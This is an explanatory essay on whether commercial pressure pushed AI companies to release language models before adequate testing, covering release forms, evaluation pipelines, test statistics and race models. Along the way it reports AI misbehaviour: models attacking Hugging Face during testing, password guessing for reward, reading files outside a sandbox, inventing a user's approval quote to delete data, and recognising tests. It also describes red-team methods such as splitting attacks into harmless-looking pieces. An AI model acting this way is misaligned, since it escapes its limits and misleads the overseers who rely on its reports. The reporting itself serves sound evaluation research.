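# Whether commercial pressure has put language models on the market before they were adequately tested

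## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

A language model is a computer program that answers text with text. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write software, and increasingly act for users by browsing the web or operating other programs. At least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week by the start of 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey to which more than 100 experts contributed.

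Critics say that AI companies, competing for users and investors, have released language models before testing them properly. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a preprint on evaluating advanced models, makes the sweeping charge that developers design their tests to confirm that a model is ready to launch rather than to find as many failures as they can. The companies answer that their testing was sufficient and that some faults appear only in real use. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets an "extremely high bar" for new models, in a statement quoted by CBS News in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

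### What companies release, and how far they can take it back

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts the text in an enormous collection of writing. Later rounds of training push it towards helpful answers and away from harmful ones. Nobody can yet read the finished weights and list what the model will do, so developers depend largely on testing to find out. The product that reaches users also includes more than the model. ChatGPT combines several models with web access and content filters, so testing a model alone and testing the product can give different results.

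A company releases a model when it makes the model available to people outside the company. It can do this in several ways, some of which it can later undo more fully than others.

With an app, the model runs on the developer's own computers and the user sees only a chat window. An API (application programming interface) lets other companies' software send requests to those same computers, so the model can work inside a bank's help desk or a clinic's note-taking tool. In both cases the developer keeps the weights, so it can watch for abuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces this arrangement, known as structured access, to the researcher Shevlane. Late fixes such as withdrawal disrupt the businesses that depend on the model, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Withdrawing a chatbot also can't take back the advice it has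 already given.

In a limited preview, the provider gives access only to a chosen group. OpenAI first opened GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the request of the US government, and launched it publicly on 9 July 2026, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Some restricted models never become public, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic sells to organisations that pass its checks and to some enterprise customers (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). When a model has few users, the provider can update or shut down every copy with little disruption, and a fault that testers missed does less damage, according to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024). OpenAI used staged release as early as 2019, when it released four sizes of GPT-2, smallest first, to leave time for risk analyses, as it explained in *Release Strategies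 and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

At the other extreme, the company publishes the model's weights, and anyone can download them, change them and run them on a private machine. Users can remove the safeguards by further training, and the developer cannot make anyone install a fix. Deleting the weights from a hosting site does not remove the copies people have already made. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, found no commonly adopted standard for when to release weights openly. Weights can also leak when a company plans a more cautious release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

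How much testing is enough depends partly on the form of release. A month might be enough for a preview with fifty firms but far too little for a downloadable model, because the company can do almost nothing about a missed fault once people have their own copies.

Models can also do damage before any release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, wrote at the time, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" (quoted in Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Mills, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026): "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Both remarks matter for policy, but a break-out during testing is a failure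 of containment and is not, on its own, evidence that a company released a model too early.

Most of the postponements that companies have announced are recent. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI's pause in August 2026 may have been the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cyber risk.

| Date | Event |
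|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages over nine months |
| 2020 | OpenAI offers GPT-3 through an API |
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| November 2023 | Governments hold the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park |
| May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o; 16 developers promise in Seoul to publish frontier safety policies |
| January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the weights of R1 |
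| August 2025 | OpenAI publishes its first open-weight models since GPT-2 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 to the public; OpenAI models under test attack Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses parts of its work on Astra |
| September 2026 | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI release new flagship models within ten days, on TecAdmin's dates; employees of Anthropic and OpenAI tell Mills that newer, unreleased models may be too dangerous to release |

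### Three claims in one

The claim that commercial pressure put models on the market too early has three parts, and each needs its own proof:

1. The developer was under commercial pressure, meaning that rivals' launches, revenue, market share or investors pulled on the decision to release.
2. The pressure shortened the testing or brought the release forward.
3. The testing that the developer did was inadequate for the use that followed.

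Some parts of the claim can be true while others are false, as an invented case shows. A company plans eight weeks of tests for a model that can answer questions and operate a web browser. The first four weeks cover the answers and the last four cover the browser. In week three a rival announces a launch, and the directors, afraid of losing customers, bring their own release forward by a month. They ship the model with the browser switched off. Commercial pressure cut the testing in half, but the skipped tests covered only the browser, which no user received. If the first four weeks were done well, the released model was adequately tested, and the third part of the claim is false. If the directors had left the browser on, the third part would very probably be true. A company with no rival in sight could also spend a year on poor tests and release a dangerous model, in which case the testing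 would be inadequate for reasons other than haste.

Commercial pressure is the easier part of the claim to support. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 as racing each other to list on the stock market. Anthropic has since listed, and on 24 November its shares fell below their offer price for the first time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Three flagship launches in ten days also look like competition, but none of this evidence shows how long any company tested its models.

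The second part of the claim requires evidence that commercial pressure influenced a particular decision, and a short testing period alone doesn't show that. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks, which fits the critics' story. But Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, gave a different explanation. Companies let outsiders in voluntarily, he said, so testers have to "stay on their good side" and take the time they are given. Either cause, or both, could explain the short testing periods.

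*The Watchtower Imperative* in effect treats the three parts as one. The preprint argues that a company that tests its own models is "structurally incapable of ensuring safety", which would make its testing inadequate however long it lasted. This conclusion seems hasty. A commercial interest in launching is a good reason to suspect bias, but it does not show that a given test missed a given fault, and OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

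### Safety is not performance

"Tested" can refer to performance or safety. Performance is accuracy and reliability, such as whether the model gets a sum right every time. Safety concerns harm, whether through deliberate misuse, bad advice, or actions that nobody authorised. Strong performance can itself make a model unsafe, for example if it writes excellent code for hackers, while a model that is bad at recommending restaurants may harm no one.

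Performance and safety overlap when people rely on a model's answers. If a model gives the wrong drug dose, that performance error becomes a safety problem when a patient takes it. Ordinary performance tests can miss such problems. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet their scores on standard benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. A developer who looked only at the benchmarks would have seen no reason to delay release.

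A company can therefore honestly report that it tested a model at length without answering the critics' question, if it spent most of that time testing performance.

### Three standards for "adequate"

People who disagree about whether testing was adequate often apply different standards, of which there are at least three.

By the narrowest standard, testing was adequate if the company followed its own rules. The large developers have published frontier safety policies, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond if they find them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, many of these policies say when testing will take place and commit the company to stop deploying a model if it develops dangerous abilities before the safeguards are ready. An advantage of this standard is that an outsider with access to the records could check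 whether the company kept its promises. But the company can change its own rules. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, that the largest companies have weakened key commitments. The policies are also narrow. Most deal with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act on their own, so a chatbot could give terrible medical advice without breaking any of them.

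Good practice in the field is a broader standard. A developer meets it by doing what careful developers do, such as inviting outside testers, paying people to try to break the safeguards (red-teaming) and publishing the results in a system card. But the companies under pressure also set the practice, so the standard falls if they all shorten their testing. The wide spread in one set of test results also suggests that developers do not hold models to one shared limit before release. Gray Swan, a testing start-up, measured how often models cheat on a task by exploiting gaps in the scoring. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These are one company's tests of one kind of fault, so they can't settle which developer was careful.

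Most of the public presumably has the third standard in mind, that the remaining risk should be acceptable for the number and kind of people who will use the model. If a fault occurs in one conversation in a million, and 700 million people each have one conversation a week, it will occur about 700 times a week. A tester who runs 10,000 conversations has roughly a 99 per cent chance of never seeing it, since (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.99. Whether 700 cases a week are tolerable depends on what happens in them and to whom, since a clumsy joke does far less harm than encouraging a teenager's suicidal thoughts.

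This third standard is also the hardest to apply. Engineers in mature safety-critical industries often must give robust figures for how rarely a system will fail, but computer scientists cannot yet do so for how rarely a model will misbehave. Bengio and colleagues observe that when a developer decides before release that a risk is acceptable, there is no established way to validate the decision. A company may therefore pass by its own rules and fail by the third standard, in which case both sides are partly right, so anyone who calls testing adequate or inadequate should say which standard they mean.

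### The evidence, and the comparison nobody can make

Economic theory can explain why and under what conditions rivals might release models early, but it cannot establish that a particular company did so on a particular date.

In The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees say they warned executives about security during testing and were told that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Their account is close to direct evidence for the second part of the claim. However, insiders see only part of the company, may have a grievance, and often speak anonymously, so readers cannot judge what they were in a position to know. OpenAI says that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reports.

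Published records, such as system cards and launch announcements, have names and dates on them. But the companies write these records themselves, and a release date doesn't show why a model came out when it did.

Failures after release are vivid and often well documented, but hindsight makes nearly all of them look preventable, including some that were not. *The Watchtower Imperative*, which criticises developers, cites attackers who planted malicious instructions in AI tools at more than ninety organisations during 2025. It classes these attacks as undetectable by testing before release, which is close to the companies' own defence.

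A cancelled release proves that a company could stop once, but it reveals little about the models the company did release. Trials of health chatbots are better controlled than the other evidence here, and they measure harm or benefit in a defined use. They are also slow, so the company may have replaced the model by the time the results come out, and they do not show why it released the model when it did.

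All of these share a deeper difficulty, which is that nobody sees what would have happened if the company had released the model later. Suppose a company releases a model in May and the model gives dangerous advice in June. To blame haste, one would have to know that releasing it in August would have prevented this. Three more months might have exposed the fault or missed it. In the meantime, people would have used something else, perhaps an older and worse model, and the company would have learned nothing from real use.

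The closest thing to a tool for judging an early release is "marginal risk", which Bengio and colleagues define as the amount a release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. However, it compares releasing a model with not releasing it, rather than with releasing it later. When companies are racing, each can also count its rivals' hurried releases as part of the existing danger and conclude that its own adds little, even as the total danger keeps growing.

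Some partial evidence is available. A schedule dated before a rival's announcement is decent evidence of what a company would have done without the pressure. When a fault comes to light, researchers can also check whether a test run on the model as released catches it, using a test that existed at the time and would have fitted into the weeks cut from the schedule. They need the original version for this, which they can usually get if the weights are open. If the model is offered through an app or an API, the company may have changed it already.

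## How a model is tested before release

Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, is a good example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is more than 200 pages long and also covers Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights. Fable is for the general public and has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and computer security, while Mythos, which is for vetted customers, has fewer. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, so the card is better evidence of which tests took place than of how good they were.

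The steps overlap in practice, but they run roughly in this order:

| Step | Who does it | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | The developer | Copies of the half-trained model | Trends and early warnings |
| Dangerous abilities | The developer, sometimes with partner firms | A version without safeguards; hard tasks | Scores to set beside those of human experts |
| Red-teaming | Specialists inside and outside the company | Usually the same unguarded version | Expert ratings and examples of harm |
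| Safeguards | The developer and hired attackers | The model with its filters on | A list of attacks that got through |
| Ordinary accuracy | The developer | The final model; sets of questions | Counts of right, wrong and withheld answers |
| External evaluation | Private testers and government institutes | Temporary access; the company's own results | A second opinion |
| Thresholds | The developer | All of the above | A judgment on which limits the model has crossed |
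| Sign-off | The developer | That judgment; the planned safeguards | General release, restricted release or none |

### From the first checkpoint to the sign-off

Testing starts while the model is still in training. Engineers save copies along the way, which Anthropic calls snapshots. Testers try several of them, so they can spot a worrying trend before the final version exists. Engineers also keep a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards and rarely refuses a request.

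Early checks in Fable 5.1's training run showed that the model was guessing passwords. Some practice tasks gave it a login screen but no password, and it earned rewards by guessing one. Anthropic then set up similar tasks that had not shown the problem in training, and all its current models tried to guess the login details every time. It removed the faulty tasks from later training runs, but too late to change Fable 5.1. The tests had found the fault, and the company released the model knowing about it. That may have been reasonable, but any objection would be to the decision to release the model rather than to the testing.

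Testers mostly measure dangerous abilities with the model's safeguards switched off, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for the earlier Claude Opus 5. On a set of virology questions that include images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221.

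Such scores don't show whether a person could carry out an attack with the model's help, so specialists also work with the model directly. Anthropic had experts in biology and chemical defence develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0, no better than a textbook or a simple web search. With so few chemists, inviting different ones could change the result.

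Next, the developer tests the model with its safeguards back on. In Fable 5.1, a simple detector screens all traffic and passes anything that looks like hacking to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic hired outside firms to try to get past these safeguards. One of them, Trajectory Labs, worked for about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, but never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers did produce one by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces and using a weaker model for the critical steps.

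Anthropic tests factual recall with questions on 41 topics, which the model must answer without looking anything up. Mythos 5.1 answered more of the questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and also more wrong ones. The two models scored about the same when Anthropic subtracted wrong answers from right ones, so a customer who saw only that net score would not know that the newer model gave more wrong answers.

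Anthropic reports that METR then had ten business days with the model. METR drew mainly on material from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee, and added a few tests of its own. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but said it had not set out to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds. This is useful, but it is more a review of the company's evidence than an independent test of the model. Government institutes also do some outside testing. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 lists tests of hacking ability by American and British government bodies and by a company called Irregular.

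Outside evaluators find problems that the developer misses. In one of thousands of trials, a partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain the test. The partner then searched its older records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same, apparently without anyone noticing. Anthropic considers the incident minor but acknowledges that external evaluators caught this and other recent cases that its own evaluations missed.

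The developer now compares the results with its frontier safety policy. In December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies. Nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and seven promised to draw out a model's full abilities in testing. Under its own policy, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help someone with basic scientific training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. For the threshold on automating AI research, Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience of using the model in their daily work, rather than on a test. The model did not seem close to replacing them.

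Test scores help a company judge whether a model is ready for release, but they rarely settle the question. Two careful people could read the same results differently, and a company with a launch date has a reason to prefer the reading that supports releasing on schedule.

The company also makes the final decision on release itself, although Anthropic says that outside testers' findings contribute to it. In February 2026 Anthropic described the release decision for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a decision to release it with one of the sets of safeguards in its policy. Taken literally, that description leaves out the option of not releasing the model, though Anthropic showed two months later that the option exists by deciding against general release for Claude Mythos Preview.

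### Where the weeks go

How dangerous a model looks depends partly on how hard the testers try. In one hacking benchmark, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a single attempt at each task, and it reached an average of 11.80 of 16 stages. When the testers' software prompted it to continue each time it stopped early, the average rose to 12.61.

The measured risk can depend heavily on the strength of the attacker used in the test. Gray Swan, a testing start-up, hid malicious instructions in material that Fable 5.1 would read while writing software, and its automated attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Against the same model in the same 40 scenarios, it succeeded in 56.87% of attempts. Anthropic objects that the stronger attacker had trained on the test scenarios, and that real criminals would seldom have this advantage.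 Still, a company that tested only with the first attacker would have published the lower figure in good faith.

Grading is also slow, at least when no machine can check the answer. Anthropic's reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and doses that were guesses. People who knew the subject tended to catch these errors, while others carried them into the next step of the plan. Anthropic concedes that the grader in one automated test of virus design may pass designs that would never work and reject some that would.

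Developers save time by having models grade test results, but this can make the grades less reliable. In one hacking benchmark, the model under test also judged whether its successful attacks had used the intended flaw. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades a transcript more leniently when told that Claude wrote it, though only by about 0.1 points out of ten. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of the card for an earlier model, objects more broadly that the graders come largely from one family of models. Their agreement may therefore reflect shared assumptions.

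Experts who need weeks to test a model have to start on an earlier version, before the final one exists. Anthropic's biology and chemistry red-teamers generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot. The company calls the snapshot representative but suspects it was worse than the released model at planning and at judging its own accuracy, and says that this modestly lowers its confidence. If the suspicion is right, the experts will have underrated the released model's danger.

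Every late repair also leaves earlier test results slightly out of date, and a developer can repeat the affected tests only if the schedule allows. Just before launch, for example, Anthropic changed the standing instructions in its consumer app because the model had sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, and the change helped in part.

### Results before and after safeguards

A developer can test a model with its safeguards on or off. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish both sets of results. The results without safeguards show how much harm is possible if somebody defeats the safeguards or steals the model's weights, and the results with them show whether the safeguards work.

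Bowen and colleagues used models that are now old and thresholds that they call arbitrary, but their results still show why testers need to measure both what a model knows and how often it complies with harmful requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75% of a set of questions on hazardous chemistry correctly, so the knowledge test alone would make them look equally dangerous. When Bowen and colleagues rewrote the questions as requests that a would-be poisoner might make, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also refused most requests, so it would look much like o1 on the compliance test alone. But it scored only 45% on the knowledge test, so o1 would be more useful to criminals who got hold of a copy without safeguards.

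Fable 5.1 has several layers of safeguards, so "before" and "after" need some care. Training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. A system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that accompanies each conversation, steers it further. Filters and monitors watch the traffic. Anthropic published results with and without the system prompt of its consumer app:

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Without the system prompt | With the app's system prompt |
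|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to single harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Appropriate behaviour throughout long conversations on suicide and self-harm | 60% (± 14 points) | 94% (± 7 points) |

Both columns leave out the monitors and filters that run in the real product, so the complete product may do better than either. But a start-up that builds a companion app on the API does not get the consumer app's instructions and must write its own. If Anthropic had published only the 94%, the start-up would have had little reason to suspect how much that result depended on the instructions. The margins of error are also wide enough that the true figure without the prompt could plausibly be below half.

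Adding safeguards does not always improve a model's behaviour, which is another reason to test the complete product. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a request, an older model often answers instead. Anthropic found that this combination behaved slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1 on its own. In Gray Swan's coding tests, the only attacks that succeeded were on requests the older model answered.

### What a clean test result is worth

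Suppose testers hold 3,000 independent conversations with a model and see no failures. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. So the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the bound is about three divided by the number of failure-free tests.

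In a service with 1.2 billion conversations a week, a bound of 0.1% on the failure rate allows up to 1.2 million failures a week. The true number may be far smaller, or even zero, but testers cannot tell from the test. To lower the bound to one in a million, they would need about 3 million conversations without a failure, and even that bound would allow up to 1,200 failures a week. Doubling the length of the testing only halves the bound, so an extra month at the same pace would leave it far above one in a million.

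All this assumes that the test conversations are independent and resemble a random sample of the conversations users will have. Conversations in real test suites often aren't independent. For one of Anthropic's new tests, on influence campaigns, experts wrote sixteen scenarios and a model turned each into ten conversations. If the 160 conversations were independent and the tested model failed none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 2%. If the ten conversations in a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, there are effectively only sixteen tests, and the bound is about 17%. Either bound applies only to conversations like those in the scenarios.

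Red-teaming deliberately picks the conversations most likely to go wrong, so a 10% success rate for attackers doesn't mean that one user in ten will see a failure. Nor can developers infer a maximum failure rate in ordinary use if every attack fails, because a lonely person three hours into a rambling conversation may run into a failure that no expert thought to look for. But red-teaming can prove that a particular failure is possible, including one that random sampling might miss in a million tries. Developers therefore need both red-teaming and random sampling.

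Anthropic accepts that some behaviours are so rare that "no feasible number of investigations could characterize them well". It caught a few by monitoring the model's use inside the company. In one case, Fable 5.1 needed a person's explicit approval to delete something, and it supplied a quotation that the person had never written. Behaviour of this general kind appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. This supports the companies' argument that some faults appear only in real use, but it also supports a longer internal trial, because the users were Anthropic's own staff.

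### Limits that more time does not remove

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the top that it can no longer distinguish between them. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities offers some reassurance, but a near-perfect score mostly shows that the test is too easy for the model. Anthropic has retired one hacking benchmark for this reason. It also skipped its automated tests of AI research for Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them.

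Saturation can make a worrying result hard to interpret. In simulated influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are fair, but another month with the same test would not have made the result clearer.

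New benchmarks would help, but they take time and money. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder hacking benchmark would require unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Developers may also train on a benchmark once it becomes popular. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, suspects this when every model scores 95%.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results are a poor guide to how it will treat customers. In June 2026, Anthropic described the rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized", so testers who read the model's written reasoning will miss some of it.

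The most recent figures cover only how often Mythos 5.1 wrote about a grader that its instructions had not mentioned. By the end of training, it did so in about 5% of the episodes that dealt with safety and good conduct, according to Anthropic. In the longer programming tasks, it did so in more than half of the episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, and the rate changed little after that. Neither figure gives the share of safety tests that the model recognised, because a remark about a grader may refer only to hidden checks on a piece of code.

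Anthropic also used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into words. In one simulated conversation spanning many months, a user had become heavily dependent on an early snapshot of the model, which declined to make the user's big decisions and kept suggesting a therapist. The tool's output described the exchange as a "reward-model scoring example", though nobody in the conversation had mentioned grading. In other transcripts, the output suggested that the model had classed the setting as fake and then did something unauthorised. Recognising a test can thus make a model look better or worse than it would be in use. Monitoring had already flagged most of these transcripts as concerning, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

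Running the same tests for longer would not solve this, because the model could recognise those too. Researchers have begun to measure how well models recognise tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and examined how well the models could tell an evaluation from real deployment.

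A model could also evade detection without recognising that it was being tested, if it misbehaved so rarely that a few thousand trials would miss it. Anthropic checked for this ability by telling its models to take a harmless action 1% of the time and running each set-up 4,000 times. Mythos 5.1 followed the same pattern as earlier models, which managed this only when the prompt supplied a source of randomness or told them to make up a random string. Without that help, they never took the action.

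## What theory predicts about competition and early release

Testing a language model for longer delays its launch, and how much the delay hurts the developer depends partly on how close its rivals are. Economists and philosophers have built simple mathematical models of this trade-off, which show the conditions under which competition shortens testing and what might lengthen it again.

### A race in which the fastest team wins

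*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early and much-cited paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models *n* teams racing to build the first true AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

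The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which gives every team a payoff of 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at complete safety if µ/(*en*) exceeds 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

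If each team knows only its own ability, the weaker teams take the bigger risks. If all abilities are public, the leader sets its safety at its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, which is just low enough that the runner-up gains nothing by undercutting it. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any abilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all abilities |
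|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them generally raise the danger. Knowing more about the teams' abilities does too, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues, although at low enmity it can be safer for everyone to know all the abilities than for each team to know only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if ability matters far more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own ability. For example, with µ = 5 and enmity *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

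### How well the race fits language models

These percentages are not estimates of the risk from any chatbot, because the market for language models has no single prize, the company that launches second can still sell its product, and bad medical advice does not end the competition for everyone. The temptation to trade safety for speed might still carry over, depending on how much companies gain from speed.

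Being first to market may be worth less than companies think. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) acknowledge in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a latecomer can copy the leader's research, learn from its customers and wait until the rules are clearer. According to an article in Lawfare, a law and security publication, AI products have few of the network effects (a product becoming more useful as more people use it) that would let an early entrant keep its market. Even so, executives who believe that being first matters will act on that belief.

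*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), which presents the model closest to the question of release dates, finds that companies deploy too early when the first one to market gains an advantage, and that this becomes more likely the more alike their technologies are. But it also finds that competition can make companies wait too long, because each hopes to learn from the other's experiments. Theory alone therefore does not settle whether a rival speeds up a launch or delays it.

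The number of companies also matters in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which assumes that an industry divides a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. The more companies share the pool, the more of it goes to speed. In a large enough market, companies race towards artificial general intelligence even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

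There is a little evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants for a game of repeated choices between "Safe", which moved a player forward one step, and "Unsafe", which moved a player forward one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the researchers' preregistered predictions, players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

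In an exploratory analysis, players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players chose more safely when they were ahead in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048), but not clearly so in another (p = 0.113). The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas a hasty release can hurt the public. So the experiment offers little beyond modest support for the idea that people copy a rival's haste.

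### When rivals could hold back together

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, treat careful development as a collective action problem. Every company would be better off if all of them were careful, but each expects to gain by cutting corners. In their model, a company does better to be careful if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

where *p* is the chance, in the company's view, that its rival will be careful. The company receives *a* if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone cuts corners and *d* if both do.

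With invented payoffs of *a* = 10, *b* = 2, *c* = 12 and *d* = 4, being careful is worth 2 + 8*p* and cutting corners is worth 4 + 8*p*, so the company cuts corners however much it trusts its rival. If customers would leave a careless company for a careful one, and this lowers *c* to 7, being careful is the better choice whenever *p* is above 0.4. The company's decision then depends on how much it trusts its rival.

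Askell and colleagues argue that companies are more likely to be careful when they trust each other more, gain more from all being careful, lose less by being careful alone, gain less by rushing while others are careful, and face worse results if everyone rushes. They add that treating the problem as a single round makes it look harder than it is, since companies that release one model after another can punish a rival in the next round for rushing.

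Repetition also changes the result about knowledge. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once and can't respond to one another. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other. When the risk of disaster is high enough relative to the profits from continuing, a firm is willing to stop because its rival will see this and stop too. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, they may race forever. But learning this sooner can also do harm when trust is moderate, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new abilities until deployment, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone reacts. Restraint seems to depend on whether rivals can verify it and respond in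 time.

A company that slows down alone achieves less than companies that slow down together. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. They take 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule. The gap is an illustration and not a forecast, because Gan took the 18 months from another group's scenario and set the strength of competition so that the racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. When one laboratory in the model adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. Some company leaders have called for a coordinated slowdown for the same reason. Gan's model concerns the speed of research, but the same logic should apply to a company that decides alone to test for longer.

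### How long to test: an invented example

A single developer's calculation shows the pressure on testing more directly. Suppose a new model has a 40% chance of containing a serious flaw that nobody has detected, and every four weeks of testing and repair halve that chance. A flawed release costs the developer $500 million. Each week of delay costs it $10 million. After *t* weeks of testing, its expected cost in millions of dollars is

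*C*(*t*) = 0.4 × 2^(−*t*/4) × *L* + *c* × *t*

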